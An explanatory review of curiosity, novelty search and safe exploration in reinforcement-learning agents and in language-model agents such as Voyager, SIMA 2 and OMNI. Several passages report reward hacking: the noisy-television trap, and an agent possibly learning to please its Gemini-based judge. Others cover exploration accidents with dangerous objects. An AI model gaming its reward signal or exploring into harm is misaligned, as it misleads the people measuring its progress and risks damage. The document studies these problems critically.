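# Curiosity, novelty seeking and open-ended goals in AI agents built on foundation models

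## Exploration, curiosity and the problem of safe exploration before language models

Artificial curiosity is the practice of rewarding a learning machine for finding or learning something new, in addition to or instead of rewarding it for a set task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed early versions in 1991, and researchers have since tested the idea mostly in small simulated worlds and video games. They now also apply it to agents built on foundation models. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model, that people can put to many uses. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes and acts over many steps. Some of the newer agents invent their own tasks, keep the skills they learn and use a language model to pick out what is interesting. This revives an old worry that a learning machine may do harm by trying things it does not understand.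 Both the methods and the worry developed before language models, in settings simple enough to show how they work.

### Why a learning agent must explore

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a reward signal. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and it then gets a new observation and a reward, which is just a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the goal as finding the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

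V(π) = expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The agent has to discover which actions are good, so it must sometimes explore, which means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn what it does. Without exploration, the agent gets stuck with the first rewarding action it finds, but if it only explores, it never uses what it has learned.

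The simplest way to explore is to add randomness. An "epsilon-greedy" agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest but, with some small probability epsilon, takes a random one. This works well enough when rewards are common but breaks down when they are rare. If the only reward requires one exact sequence of twenty moves, with four moves to choose from at each step, random play will find it about once in a trillion attempts. Until then, every attempt scores zero, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

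The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles to collect keys and open doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of that room once every few million.

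### Paying an agent for novelty

The usual remedy is to add a second reward that does not depend on the task:

total reward = task reward + intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent's own algorithm generates for novelty, surprise or learning. Novelty here means difference from what the agent has seen before, by some stated measure. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about which measure to use.

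The oldest measure is a count. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the algorithm pays

r = 1/n(s) or r = 1/√n(s)

so that a place is worth less with every visit. This is hard to apply when the state is a camera image or a game screen, because the agent will rarely see exactly the same picture twice and almost every count stays at zero or one. Researchers have worked around this with "pseudo-counts", which estimate how often the agent has seen something similar.

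Another approach is to pay for prediction error. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and gets a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. In the notation of Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, who restate Schmidhuber's early proposals, the reward is

r = ‖θ(s, a) − s′‖

where θ(s, a) is the state the model predicted, s′ is the state that actually followed, and the bars measure the distance between them. Familiar situations are easy to predict and pay little.

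This works surprisingly well in games. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward and no signal that a game had ended. In three quarters of the Atari games, one version of the curious agent scored more points than random play. In *Breakout*, knocking out bricks creates more complicated patterns that are harder to predict, so the agent learned to keep the ball in play, which also earned it points. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end, an agent trained only on that reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

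As the study acknowledges, however, people design games so that a player who keeps looking for new things makes progress. Novelty and success go together in *Breakout* because of this design, and there is no general reason to expect the same outside designed environments. Even within the Atari set, some curious agents did worse than random ones.

### The noisy television

Prediction error has a more basic flaw. If a television in the maze shows static, the next frame is random and the agent can never learn to predict it. The prediction error stays high, so an agent rewarded for it should stay in front of the television. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested this by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if the run was long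 enough.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a theoretical treatment of intrinsic rewards, classifies watching a noisy television as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. The designers wanted the agent to learn about its world and used prediction error as a proxy for learning, but noise can keep prediction error high even when the agent is learning nothing.

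Randomness in an agent's own controls can trap it just as a television can. Researchers ran *Montezuma's Revenge* so that the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near a doorway, it could not predict whether its next step would carry it through, so the doorway kept surprising it.

One of several repairs is to have the model predict only the features of the scene that the agent's actions can affect, which removes static the agent can't control. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this fails when the agent can affect the noise, for example with the TV's remote control.

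Random network distillation, usually shortened to RND, changes the question that the agent has to answer. Burda and colleagues take a neural network f, set its weights at random and freeze it. A second network g trains to copy f's output on whatever the agent sees. The intrinsic reward for an observation x is the copying error:

r = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

Because g trains only on what the agent has encountered, it matches f well on familiar screens and badly on new ones. The output of f is meaningless, but RND only needs it as a fixed target for g to predict. A prediction can fail for four reasons: the model has seen few similar examples, the answer is random, the model is too limited or lacks some information, or training has failed to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. RND rules out randomness and limited capacity, because the frozen network f always gives the same output for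 the same input and g can be made large enough to match it.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same learning method without a bonus, 400 for a bonus based on predicting the next observation, and 4,753 for an average human player. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms. However, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the RND reward is a distance in an arbitrary space with no clear interpretation, and that how fast it fades with repeated visits depends on how the network happens to train.

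The repair that goes most directly to the flaw is to pay for learning progress, that is, for how fast the agent is improving at a prediction or a task. Take the model's error on a transition, train the model on that transition once, and measure the error again:

r = e(before) − e(after)

Suppose the reward is the drop in the agent's error after training. If the error on a patch of static is 7 before training and 7 after, the reward is zero, however surprising the static was. If the error on an unfamiliar but regular pattern falls from 5 to 4, the reward is 1, and it drops to zero once the agent has fully learned the pattern. The agent should therefore lose interest in patterns it has already learned and in noise it can never learn to predict.

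Bhaskara and Wang compared the rewards directly in a noisy-television world, a grid of 30 by 30 cells where each cell shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same picture, so the agent can learn it. In the other half, the picture is fresh random noise at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the agent's model's prediction error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

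| What the agent gets paid for | Final error on the learnable half (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |

The agent with the prediction-error reward spent essentially all its time in the noisy half after the first few thousand steps and learned almost nothing. Rewarding learning progress mostly fixes this, but it still did slightly worse than random moves because a single before-and-after comparison is a very noisy estimate of whether the agent is learning. Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in the last row, trains an additional network to estimate the irreducible part of the error and subtracts it. I would not read much into how well random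 moves did, since the grid has no obstacles and a random walk easily drifts into the useful half, which does not happen in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

In the two RND rows, RND copes when its input is the agent's position but fails when its input is the noisy picture, because every patch of static is new to the agent. *BAMDP Shaping* notes that an agent that isn't distracted by a television flipping between a few preset images might still stay forever in front of one with an endless supply of new images. Something can be new without being worth learning. People now call the quality of being worth learning "interestingness", and none of these formulas captures it fully.

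### Searching for novelty without a goal

In all of this work, novelty is a means of reaching rewards that are hard to find. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, made the stronger claim that for some problems it is better to drop the goal.

Lehman and Stanley worked with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate programs, score each one, and copy the best scorers with small random changes. The score normally measures closeness to the goal, but Lehman and Stanley argue that this often leads the search away from it. In a woven finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, and to escape you must first push them further in. A score based on closeness to freedom would eliminate every candidate that pushed. The intermediate steps to a solution, which they call stepping stones, may look nothing like it, and the more ambitious the goal,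 the harder they are to predict.

Novelty search scores each candidate by how different its behaviour is from anything tried before. The algorithm keeps an archive, a growing store of past behaviours that were novel when they appeared. For a new behaviour x it finds the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the archive and the current population, and averages the distances:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

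The algorithm selects behaviours with a high novelty score ρ for reproduction, and adds a behaviour to the archive if its ρ exceeds a threshold. For example, it first rewards a two-legged robot that cannot yet walk for falling over in new ways. Once the robot has run out of new ways to fall, it can only do something new by staying upright briefly.

The main experiment evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lay close to the goal. Goal-directed search scored robots by how near they finished to the goal, and novelty search by how far they finished from where other robots had finished. On the hard maze, novelty search produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search succeeded in 3, no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later found the same pattern in other mazes. In the most deceptive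 one, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in none.

I find the result convincing evidence that pursuing a goal directly can keep a search from reaching it, but how far it generalises is less clear. In follow-up experiments, Lehman and Stanley found two limits. When they opened the outer walls, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because there were now endless new places to end up and nearly all of them had nothing to do with the maze. Goal-directed search also did poorly, succeeding in 2 of 100. When they defined a robot's behaviour as its distance from the goal, which lumps together robots in quite different parts of the maze, novelty search's success rate on the original hard maze fell to 11 in 40. So novelty search still needs a person to choose which differences in behaviour count, and an environment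 small enough for the search to exhaust the uninteresting ones.

Lehman and Stanley saw their method as a step towards open-endedness. The idea is modelled on natural evolution, which has kept producing new forms without a final objective. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from; a later section gives the formal definition. Television static is always new, but it is not open-ended because an observer cannot learn anything from it.

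### Safe exploration

In the examples so far, a bad exploratory action has only wasted time, which is about the worst it can do in a video game or simulated maze. But some of what the game-playing agents did would look alarming outside a simulation.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* removed the signal that tells an agent a game is over, so death became an event like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents mostly did avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times. By contrast, once an RND agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because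 they are hard to get into and so remain rare in the agent's experience. They saw this behaviour while watching the agents, but did not measure how often it happened or test the explanation. The explanation is still plausible, and it would not be special to games. Sensible behaviour keeps an agent away from danger, so a novelty measure will tend to rate danger highly.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It defines safe exploration as ensuring that an agent's exploratory actions do not lead to harmful or irreversible consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. In the paper's running example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with different ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Unlike reward hacking,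 this problem can arise even when the robot's objective is correct. The robot would avoid the outlet if it had full knowledge, but it can cause harm while it is still learning. An exploration accident is harm of this kind, caused by an action taken in order to learn or to find something new.

In 2016, designers usually hard-coded ways for agents to avoid specific dangers. A learning helicopter, for example, could have a fixed routine that took over whenever it flew too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this would work as long as only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Their paper also lists more general remedies, such as exploring in simulation or asking a human first.

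"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that an agent could often use prior knowledge to avoid dangerous exploration. Someone who wants to learn about tigers could buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Random exploration cannot use such knowledge, and neither can another common strategy, which treats everything unknown as promising until proven otherwise. An agent that used it could skip the worst experiments without giving up much.

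The other remark is that an agent following a consistent exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than one that acts at random, since "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions". In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a random agent needs millions of steps to leave the first room because its actions largely cancel out. That makes random action a hopeless way to explore, but it also gives some protection, because most disasters take several deliberate steps to reach. An agent that gets through 22 rooms can reach many more places where something can go badly wrong.

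A mathematical result shows how serious the problem of safe exploration is for an agent that tries to find everything out. Much reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can get from any state back to any other, so that every mistake is recoverable, as in a game that restarts. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually behave as well as possible from wherever they then stand. They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it has lost even the ability to get itself destroyed.

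The proof relies on the fact that such an agent must keep trying everything. For any sequence of actions that has gone badly every time so far, there is a possible world, identical to the real one up to now, in which doing it once more brings maximal reward forever. The agent's guarantee covers that world too, so the agent can never stop checking. If each attempt carries at least a fixed chance ε of destruction, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that the real world does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

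Cohen and colleagues recount that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. They show that an agent which weighs the likely gain from an experiment against the likely loss may likewise explore early on and then stop, once the gain no longer justifies another attempt. Such an agent gives up the guarantee and never learns what the experiments it skipped would have shown. The theorem shows that safety has to come from something other than thorough exploration, most obviously from knowledge of the world that the agent has before it starts. I don't read it as a forecast that curious machines will destroy themselves.

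The agents of 2016 had very little prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous, whereas a language model's training data contain a great deal of it. But agents built on language models can also make plans and follow them over many steps, which Amodei and colleagues thought might make exploration more dangerous. It is therefore unclear whether exploration by these agents is more or less dangerous overall.

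Four views have formed on exploration and curiosity in AI agents. One is that language models give exploration a direction, so an agent can find useful things with far fewer undirected trials. Another is that agents which keep inventing new goals are harder to predict and control than any that explored at random. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) defend a third view in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, that today's language-model agents are not curious because they vary their outputs at random without updating any model of the world they act in. Others think curiosity could make AI safer, since a machine that values learning has some reason to protect what it can learn from.

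## The case that language models give exploration direction: Voyager and its skill library

The agents that played *Montezuma's Revenge* had to learn by trial and error that keys are useful and skulls are deadly. A language model has been trained on text about both, so it can guess what is worth trying and what to do first. Optimists about language-model agents expect this to make exploration much more efficient, and perhaps safer. The evidence is far better for efficiency than for safety.

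The best-known example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, make nearly all of the agent's decisions. They never retrained GPT-4, so Voyager stored everything it learned outside the model, as text and program code.

Minecraft has no set goal. Players explore a large landscape, gather materials and make items, many of which require other items first. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron, and an iron one to mine diamond. Players call this chain the tech tree. A player acting at random makes little progress through it, but the internet has many explanations of how it works.

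### One cycle of Voyager

Voyager begins each cycle by prompting GPT-4 for a task. The prompt includes the line "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". It also describes the bot's inventory and surroundings, and lists the tasks it has completed and failed. The prompt's rules require the next task to be "novel and interesting", but not too hard for the bot's current skills and supplies. The task must be a short phrase, such as "Mine 3 iron ore". The rules also exclude building a shelter, even at night, because the bot would then stay in one place.

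This is an automatic curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that an algorithm chooses to suit the agent's current abilities. Wang and colleagues call it an "in-context form of *novelty search*", but it only loosely resembles Lehman and Stanley's method, because Voyager has no formula for novelty. Instead, GPT-4 judges what would be new and interesting from the list of past tasks. Researchers working on another system, OMNI, have studied this kind of judgement directly.

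GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program to carry out the task. The program controls the bot through Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft, and functions that Wang and colleagues built on it. For example, one function finds and mines a given type of block, and another kills a given creature and picks up what it drops.

The first attempt often fails. The game might report that the bot needs two more planks to make sticks, or the program might crash because it refers to an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. Voyager puts these messages into the next prompt along with the old code, and GPT-4 writes a new version. After each run, a second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic. Given the task and the bot's current state, it judges whether the task succeeded and suggests a fix if not. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager records the task as failed and switches to a different one,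 though it can retry the failed one later.

If the critic approves, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a short description of the program. Voyager converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores the program under it in the skill library. For each new task, Voyager makes an embedding of a rough plan and the latest feedback from the game, and adds the five skills with the closest embeddings to GPT-4's prompt. In 309 test retrievals, the relevant skill was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

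### How Voyager reuses a skill

One program in the paper's appendix smelts five pieces of raw iron. It first checks whether the bot has a furnace. If not, it calls craftFurnace, a skill that Voyager had learned earlier, so GPT-4 did not have to work out again how to make one. The program then places the furnace in an empty space next to the bot and smelts the iron with coal. Later programs can call this one in the same way, so skills build on each other, and a person can read any of them.

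A program with a bug can pass the test for admitting a skill, because the critic checks only the state of the bot after the run, not the code. The stored program for making wooden planks has such a bug. If the bot has no logs, the program mines one, but then tries to choose the type of plank from the empty result of its earlier search, and fails. It works whenever the bot already has a log, as it presumably did when the critic approved the program.

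The critic's instructions also allow indirect evidence. Rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the bot killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that it ate. The bot could have had either before the task began, so the critic can wrongly mark a task as complete. In Minecraft such mistakes lead to a few retries, but they matter more for agents that store and reuse tools on real computers, as a later section discusses.

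### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three existing methods for language-model agents. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a goal into subgoals. None of these methods was designed for Minecraft, so they adapted them and told the agents to explore and get as many items as possible. They ran each method three times, with 160 prompting iterations per run. An iteration is one round of asking the model for code.

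Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs, an average of 63. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25. Reflexion got five items every time, and ReAct never got more than four. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents. The table gives the average number of iterations each method took to make its first tool of each material.

| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
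|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

The paper's headline figure, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, comes from the table's first column. It is rough because AutoGPT's average of 92 has a spread of 72 over only three runs. The appendix also lists no tools among the items from one AutoGPT run, although the table shows AutoGPT making iron tools in all three, so the list and the table may come from different runs. Still, these problems are too small to explain the gap between Voyager and the others. The skill library made little difference for wooden and stone tools but began to help with iron ones.

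Wang and colleagues then tested whether the skills would transfer. They put the bot in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it for four new items: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking about 18 to 21 iterations each. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but took about 26 to 36 iterations. AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library and in none without it. The skills therefore save time and can help a different agent, but most of Voyager's ability does not depend on them.

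To find out what it does depend on, Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time:

- With tasks in random order, Voyager found 93% fewer items.
- Without the critic, it found 73% fewer.
- With GPT-3.5 writing the code, it found less than a fifth as many.
- Without the skill library, its discoveries levelled off in the later part of the run.

The 93% drop is weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-4 gives exploration a useful direction, because random order is a very weak alternative. The random version picked each task from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so it could assign a diamond sword to a bot that had no materials. Wang and colleagues also tried a list of tasks written by a person, which did worse than GPT-4's choices. But its ten steps all led to a single diamond, so it was a poor guide to collecting many different things.

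Neither comparison separates GPT-4's sense of what is interesting from its knowledge of Minecraft recipes. A better test would have compared GPT-4 with a fixed script that went through all the recipes in a workable order. If the script had done as well, knowing the recipes would have been enough.

### What exploration cost

According to the paper's appendix, when Voyager's bot died, the system revived it on the nearest ground with everything it had been carrying. A player who dies in the ordinary game drops their belongings and may lose them, but Voyager's bot lost little more than some time.

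Other design choices also put little weight on danger. Monsters come out at night, but the rules forbid shelters. The prompt for choosing tasks leaves out the bot's health until the bot has completed 15 tasks. One stored skill is named catchFiveFishSafely, but its code never checks for danger. Its only precaution is to try again if something interrupts the fishing.

The experiment therefore can't show whether a language model's knowledge makes exploration safer. GPT-4 surely knew that lava is dangerous, and this may have kept the bot away from it, but the paper does not report how often the bot died, and its scores do not count deaths. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about agents that can be permanently destroyed by their mistakes, a risk Voyager did not face. Wang and colleagues call Minecraft "safe and harmless" and write that people would need to add safety constraints before using the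 method on physical robots.

The ready-made control functions removed another source of trial and error. Voyager's programs get the names and positions of nearby blocks directly from the game, and Mineflayer handles the walking and digging, so the bot never had to learn to see or move. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not compare it with agents that play from screen images.

*SIMA 2* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about an agent that does play from the screen, gives some idea of how much this help matters. The researchers tested ordinary Gemini models, Google's foundation models, on tasks in games and research simulations that had to be completed by keyboard and mouse. The smaller model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one 7.0%, so knowing a lot about the world was not enough to act in it.

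Voyager also could not see what it built, so its rules exclude building tasks. It did build a house and a portal when a person looked at the structure and described the mistakes. *VoyagerVision* (2025) added images so that the agent could attempt building on its own.

### How much depended on knowing the game

Minecraft is one of the most written-about games, and GPT-4 was trained on much of that writing. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, argue that this made a crucial part of discovery trivial. If the task is to get rotten flesh, GPT-4 can predict as soon as a zombie appears that killing it will work, whereas a player new to the game would have to find out.

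One experiment tested what happens without such knowledge, using a puzzle with 9 to 11 locked doors. All the objects have random single letters for names, so nothing a model has read will help it guess what they do. Examining a door produces a random key and a random type of shard. A player can keep examining doors until it has every key, but one particular pair of shards combines into a machine that produces the key to any door.

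Larger models generally solved the puzzle more often, but once they held the right shards, they were less likely to build the machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the company's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

In a second test, models had to do long division and could call several tools with meaningless names, one of which returned the answer. In the Qwen3.5 family of open models, the smallest found the working tool 29% of the time and the largest only 2%. The largest solved 157 of 180 problems by doing the division itself, so it had little need for a tool. When the prompt mentioned that one of the tools could solve the problem, the largest model found the working tool 60% of the time.

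The larger models can explore unfamiliar tools, but they mostly don't when they have a method that works and no hint of a better one. This is sensible for a single division problem but a serious weakness in an agent meant to make discoveries. A line in the prompt can partly fix it, and Voyager's standing instruction to discover diverse things may serve the same purpose. The tests were small, and the Qwen models in the division test ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. Even so, the results suggest that the optimists' argument is weakest in places that nobody has written about, where exploration would be most valuable.

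### Later agents that set their own tasks

Voyager's skill library seems to have spread further than its self-set tasks. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes OS-Copilot, which applies the library idea to general computer use. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), several coding agents now share a standard format in which a skill is a folder of instructions and optional scripts. But people still write most of these skills by hand, which means that many agents have libraries of skills they did not discover themselves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Odyssey, a later Minecraft agent, was also given its skills: its makers supplied 223, some adapted from Voyager's.

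Some newer systems are also stricter about what they store. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ASPIRE, a robot system that adds a skill to its shared library only after a fresh agent has repeated the success. Voyager's plank program might have failed this test if the second agent had started without a wooden log.

Several recent game-playing agents set their own goals, but some provide little evidence about how well this works. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that plays Pokémon with primary, secondary and tertiary goals, plus further goals such as exploration. The agent explores partly because its prompt instructs it to, and it receives some data from the game's memory. In *PokéAI*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025) designed a planning agent that invents tasks for a second agent to carry out. Their results cover only the part that fights battles, which won 80.8% of 50 encounters.

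The agent in *SIMA 2* is a small Gemini model trained further on recordings of people playing games, and it uses only the screen, keyboard and mouse. When it learns a new game, a second Gemini model proposes tasks that look achievable from the current situation, and a third scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

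Google DeepMind tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not part of the agent's training. ASKA first came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained much less text about it than about Minecraft. At first, the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players.

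Those scores came from the same Gemini-based judge that provided the training signal, so part of the improvement could reflect learning to score well with that judge rather than learning to play better. A second test is more convincing. After practising tasks that Gemini had proposed, the agent followed a person's instructions through ASKA's tech tree and built a shelter within an hour, while the original agent made much less progress. People still set the overall direction by prompting Gemini to focus its proposed tasks on skills that help a player advance in the game.

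A bad habit is also likely to be harder to remove from SIMA 2 than from Voyager. A person who finds a bad skill in Voyager's library can delete it, whereas a habit that SIMA 2 has learned is spread through the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that retrain their model from agents that change only the prompts, memory and tools around it, and describes the second kind of change as typically easier to reverse.

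Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, brought Voyager's approach to robots. Before it has any assignment, their system spends time playing: it proposes tasks, writes programs to attempt them and stores the code that works. A language model suggests the tasks, but a formula chooses among them:

score = N × F, with F = 4r(1 − r)

N measures novelty. It is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over every pairing of an object with a skill that the task needs, where n is how often the system has tried that pairing. Earlier curiosity researchers used similar visit counts. F depends on r, a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. F is highest at r = 0.5 and falls to zero for skills that always work or always fail. A completely new task with r = 0.5 scores 1. After three attempts at the same pairings, its score drops to 0.5 if r hasn't changed.

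Zhang and colleagues gave the resulting skills to a standard robot agent and tested it on 60 new tasks in simulation. It succeeded 23.2% of the time with no skills from play, 24.7% with skills from 50 rounds of randomly chosen play, and 32.3% with skills from 50 rounds of curious play. This is better evidence for directed exploration than Voyager's comparison with a random curriculum, because both kinds of play had the same number of rounds and the test used tasks that the system had not chosen. Most of the benefit came from tasks that tested how the robot handled different objects, and random play did somewhat better on tasks about spatial arrangement.

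On a physical robot, the skills raised successes from 24 to 31 in 80 attempts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All of the play took place in simulation, one of the precautions Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016, so the system, like Voyager, could explore without breaking anything real. The physical robot only used skills the system had already learned.

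## Using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting

The Voyager experiments could not separate GPT-4's judgement of which tasks are interesting from its knowledge of Minecraft recipes. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), a method for choosing an agent's training tasks, relies on a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped develop OMNI, had earlier proposed novelty search, which works only if a person chooses which differences in behaviour count as novel.

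*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that hand-written formulas for novelty or interest keep failing in the same way. An agent rewarded for being different can score well by producing endless trivial variations. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Rewarding learning progress deals with the noisy television problem, but an agent can also make steady progress on things that are not worth learning, such as endless slightly different ways to rearrange the silverware.

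Their alternative is to leave interestingness undefined and have a program ask a language model which tasks are interesting. People write a great deal about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on that writing may have learned a usable sense of both.

### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI trains an agent by reinforcement learning on a long list of tasks and decides how often the agent practises each one. The agent sees a description of the task along with its surroundings and earns a reward for completing it. At regular intervals, OMNI tests the agent on every task and updates the schedule:

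1. It corrects each success rate for luck, using the success rate of an agent that acts at random: p = (measured rate − random rate) / (1 − random rate).
2. It updates a fast average, recent = 0.1 × p + 0.9 × (old recent), and a slow one that trails behind it, gradual = 0.1 × recent + 0.9 × (old gradual).
3. It passes both averages through f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)), which magnifies differences between low success rates.
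4. It takes the gap between the two results as learning progress: LP = |f(recent) − f(gradual)|.
5. It converts learning progress into weights, with most of the weight on the tasks where progress is greatest.
6. It multiplies the weight of every task that the language model calls boring by 0.001, leaves the others alone, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 5% to 10% counts as 0.18, while a rise from 85% to 90% counts as 0.007, so the agent mostly practises tasks it is just beginning to manage. LP ignores the direction of change, so a falling success rate also raises LP, and the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.

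OMNI labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting, then asks the language model which of the remaining tasks would be boring for an agent that can already do that one. It repeats this with the most successful unlabeled task until every task has a label. If "collect wood" comes first, the model should label "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next interesting task might be "place table". The model therefore compares tasks instead of rating each on its own, which in practice is closer to spotting repetition than to judging interest in general.

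Suppose one interesting task and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress. Without the filter, each gets 1/91 of the training, or about 1%. With the filter, the interesting task has a weight of 1 and each boring task has a weight of 0.001. The boring tasks' weights add up to 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, so the interesting task gets 1/1.09 of the training, or about 92%.

### What the tests of OMNI found

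Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones that repeated these with a number attached. They also added 1,023 placeholders for tasks far too hard for the agent, which it always failed. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. In a second test, GPT-4 judged 1,364 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as "go to a red ball". The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

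| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all 105 possible tasks | Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI, 1,364 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| OMNI (learning progress and the model's verdict) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

With the filter, the agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. This is probably because the harder items in Crafter require several units of wood or stone, so an agent that learns to make them also learns to collect more than one unit. In BabyAI, the filter raised the average success rate over all tasks only from 0.59% to 0.75%.

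Zhang and colleagues also ran an "oracle", a version of OMNI that used their own list of interesting tasks instead of asking a language model. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both worlds, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence of human-like taste than it sounds. The researchers decided that numbered repeats were boring, and the examples in GPT-3's prompt labelled some repeats that way. For an agent that can collect wood, the prompt marks both "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting. The near match therefore shows that a language model can apply a rule about repetition after seeing a few examples. It provides little evidence about whether the model's judgments would match people's on cases that nobody had sorted in advance.

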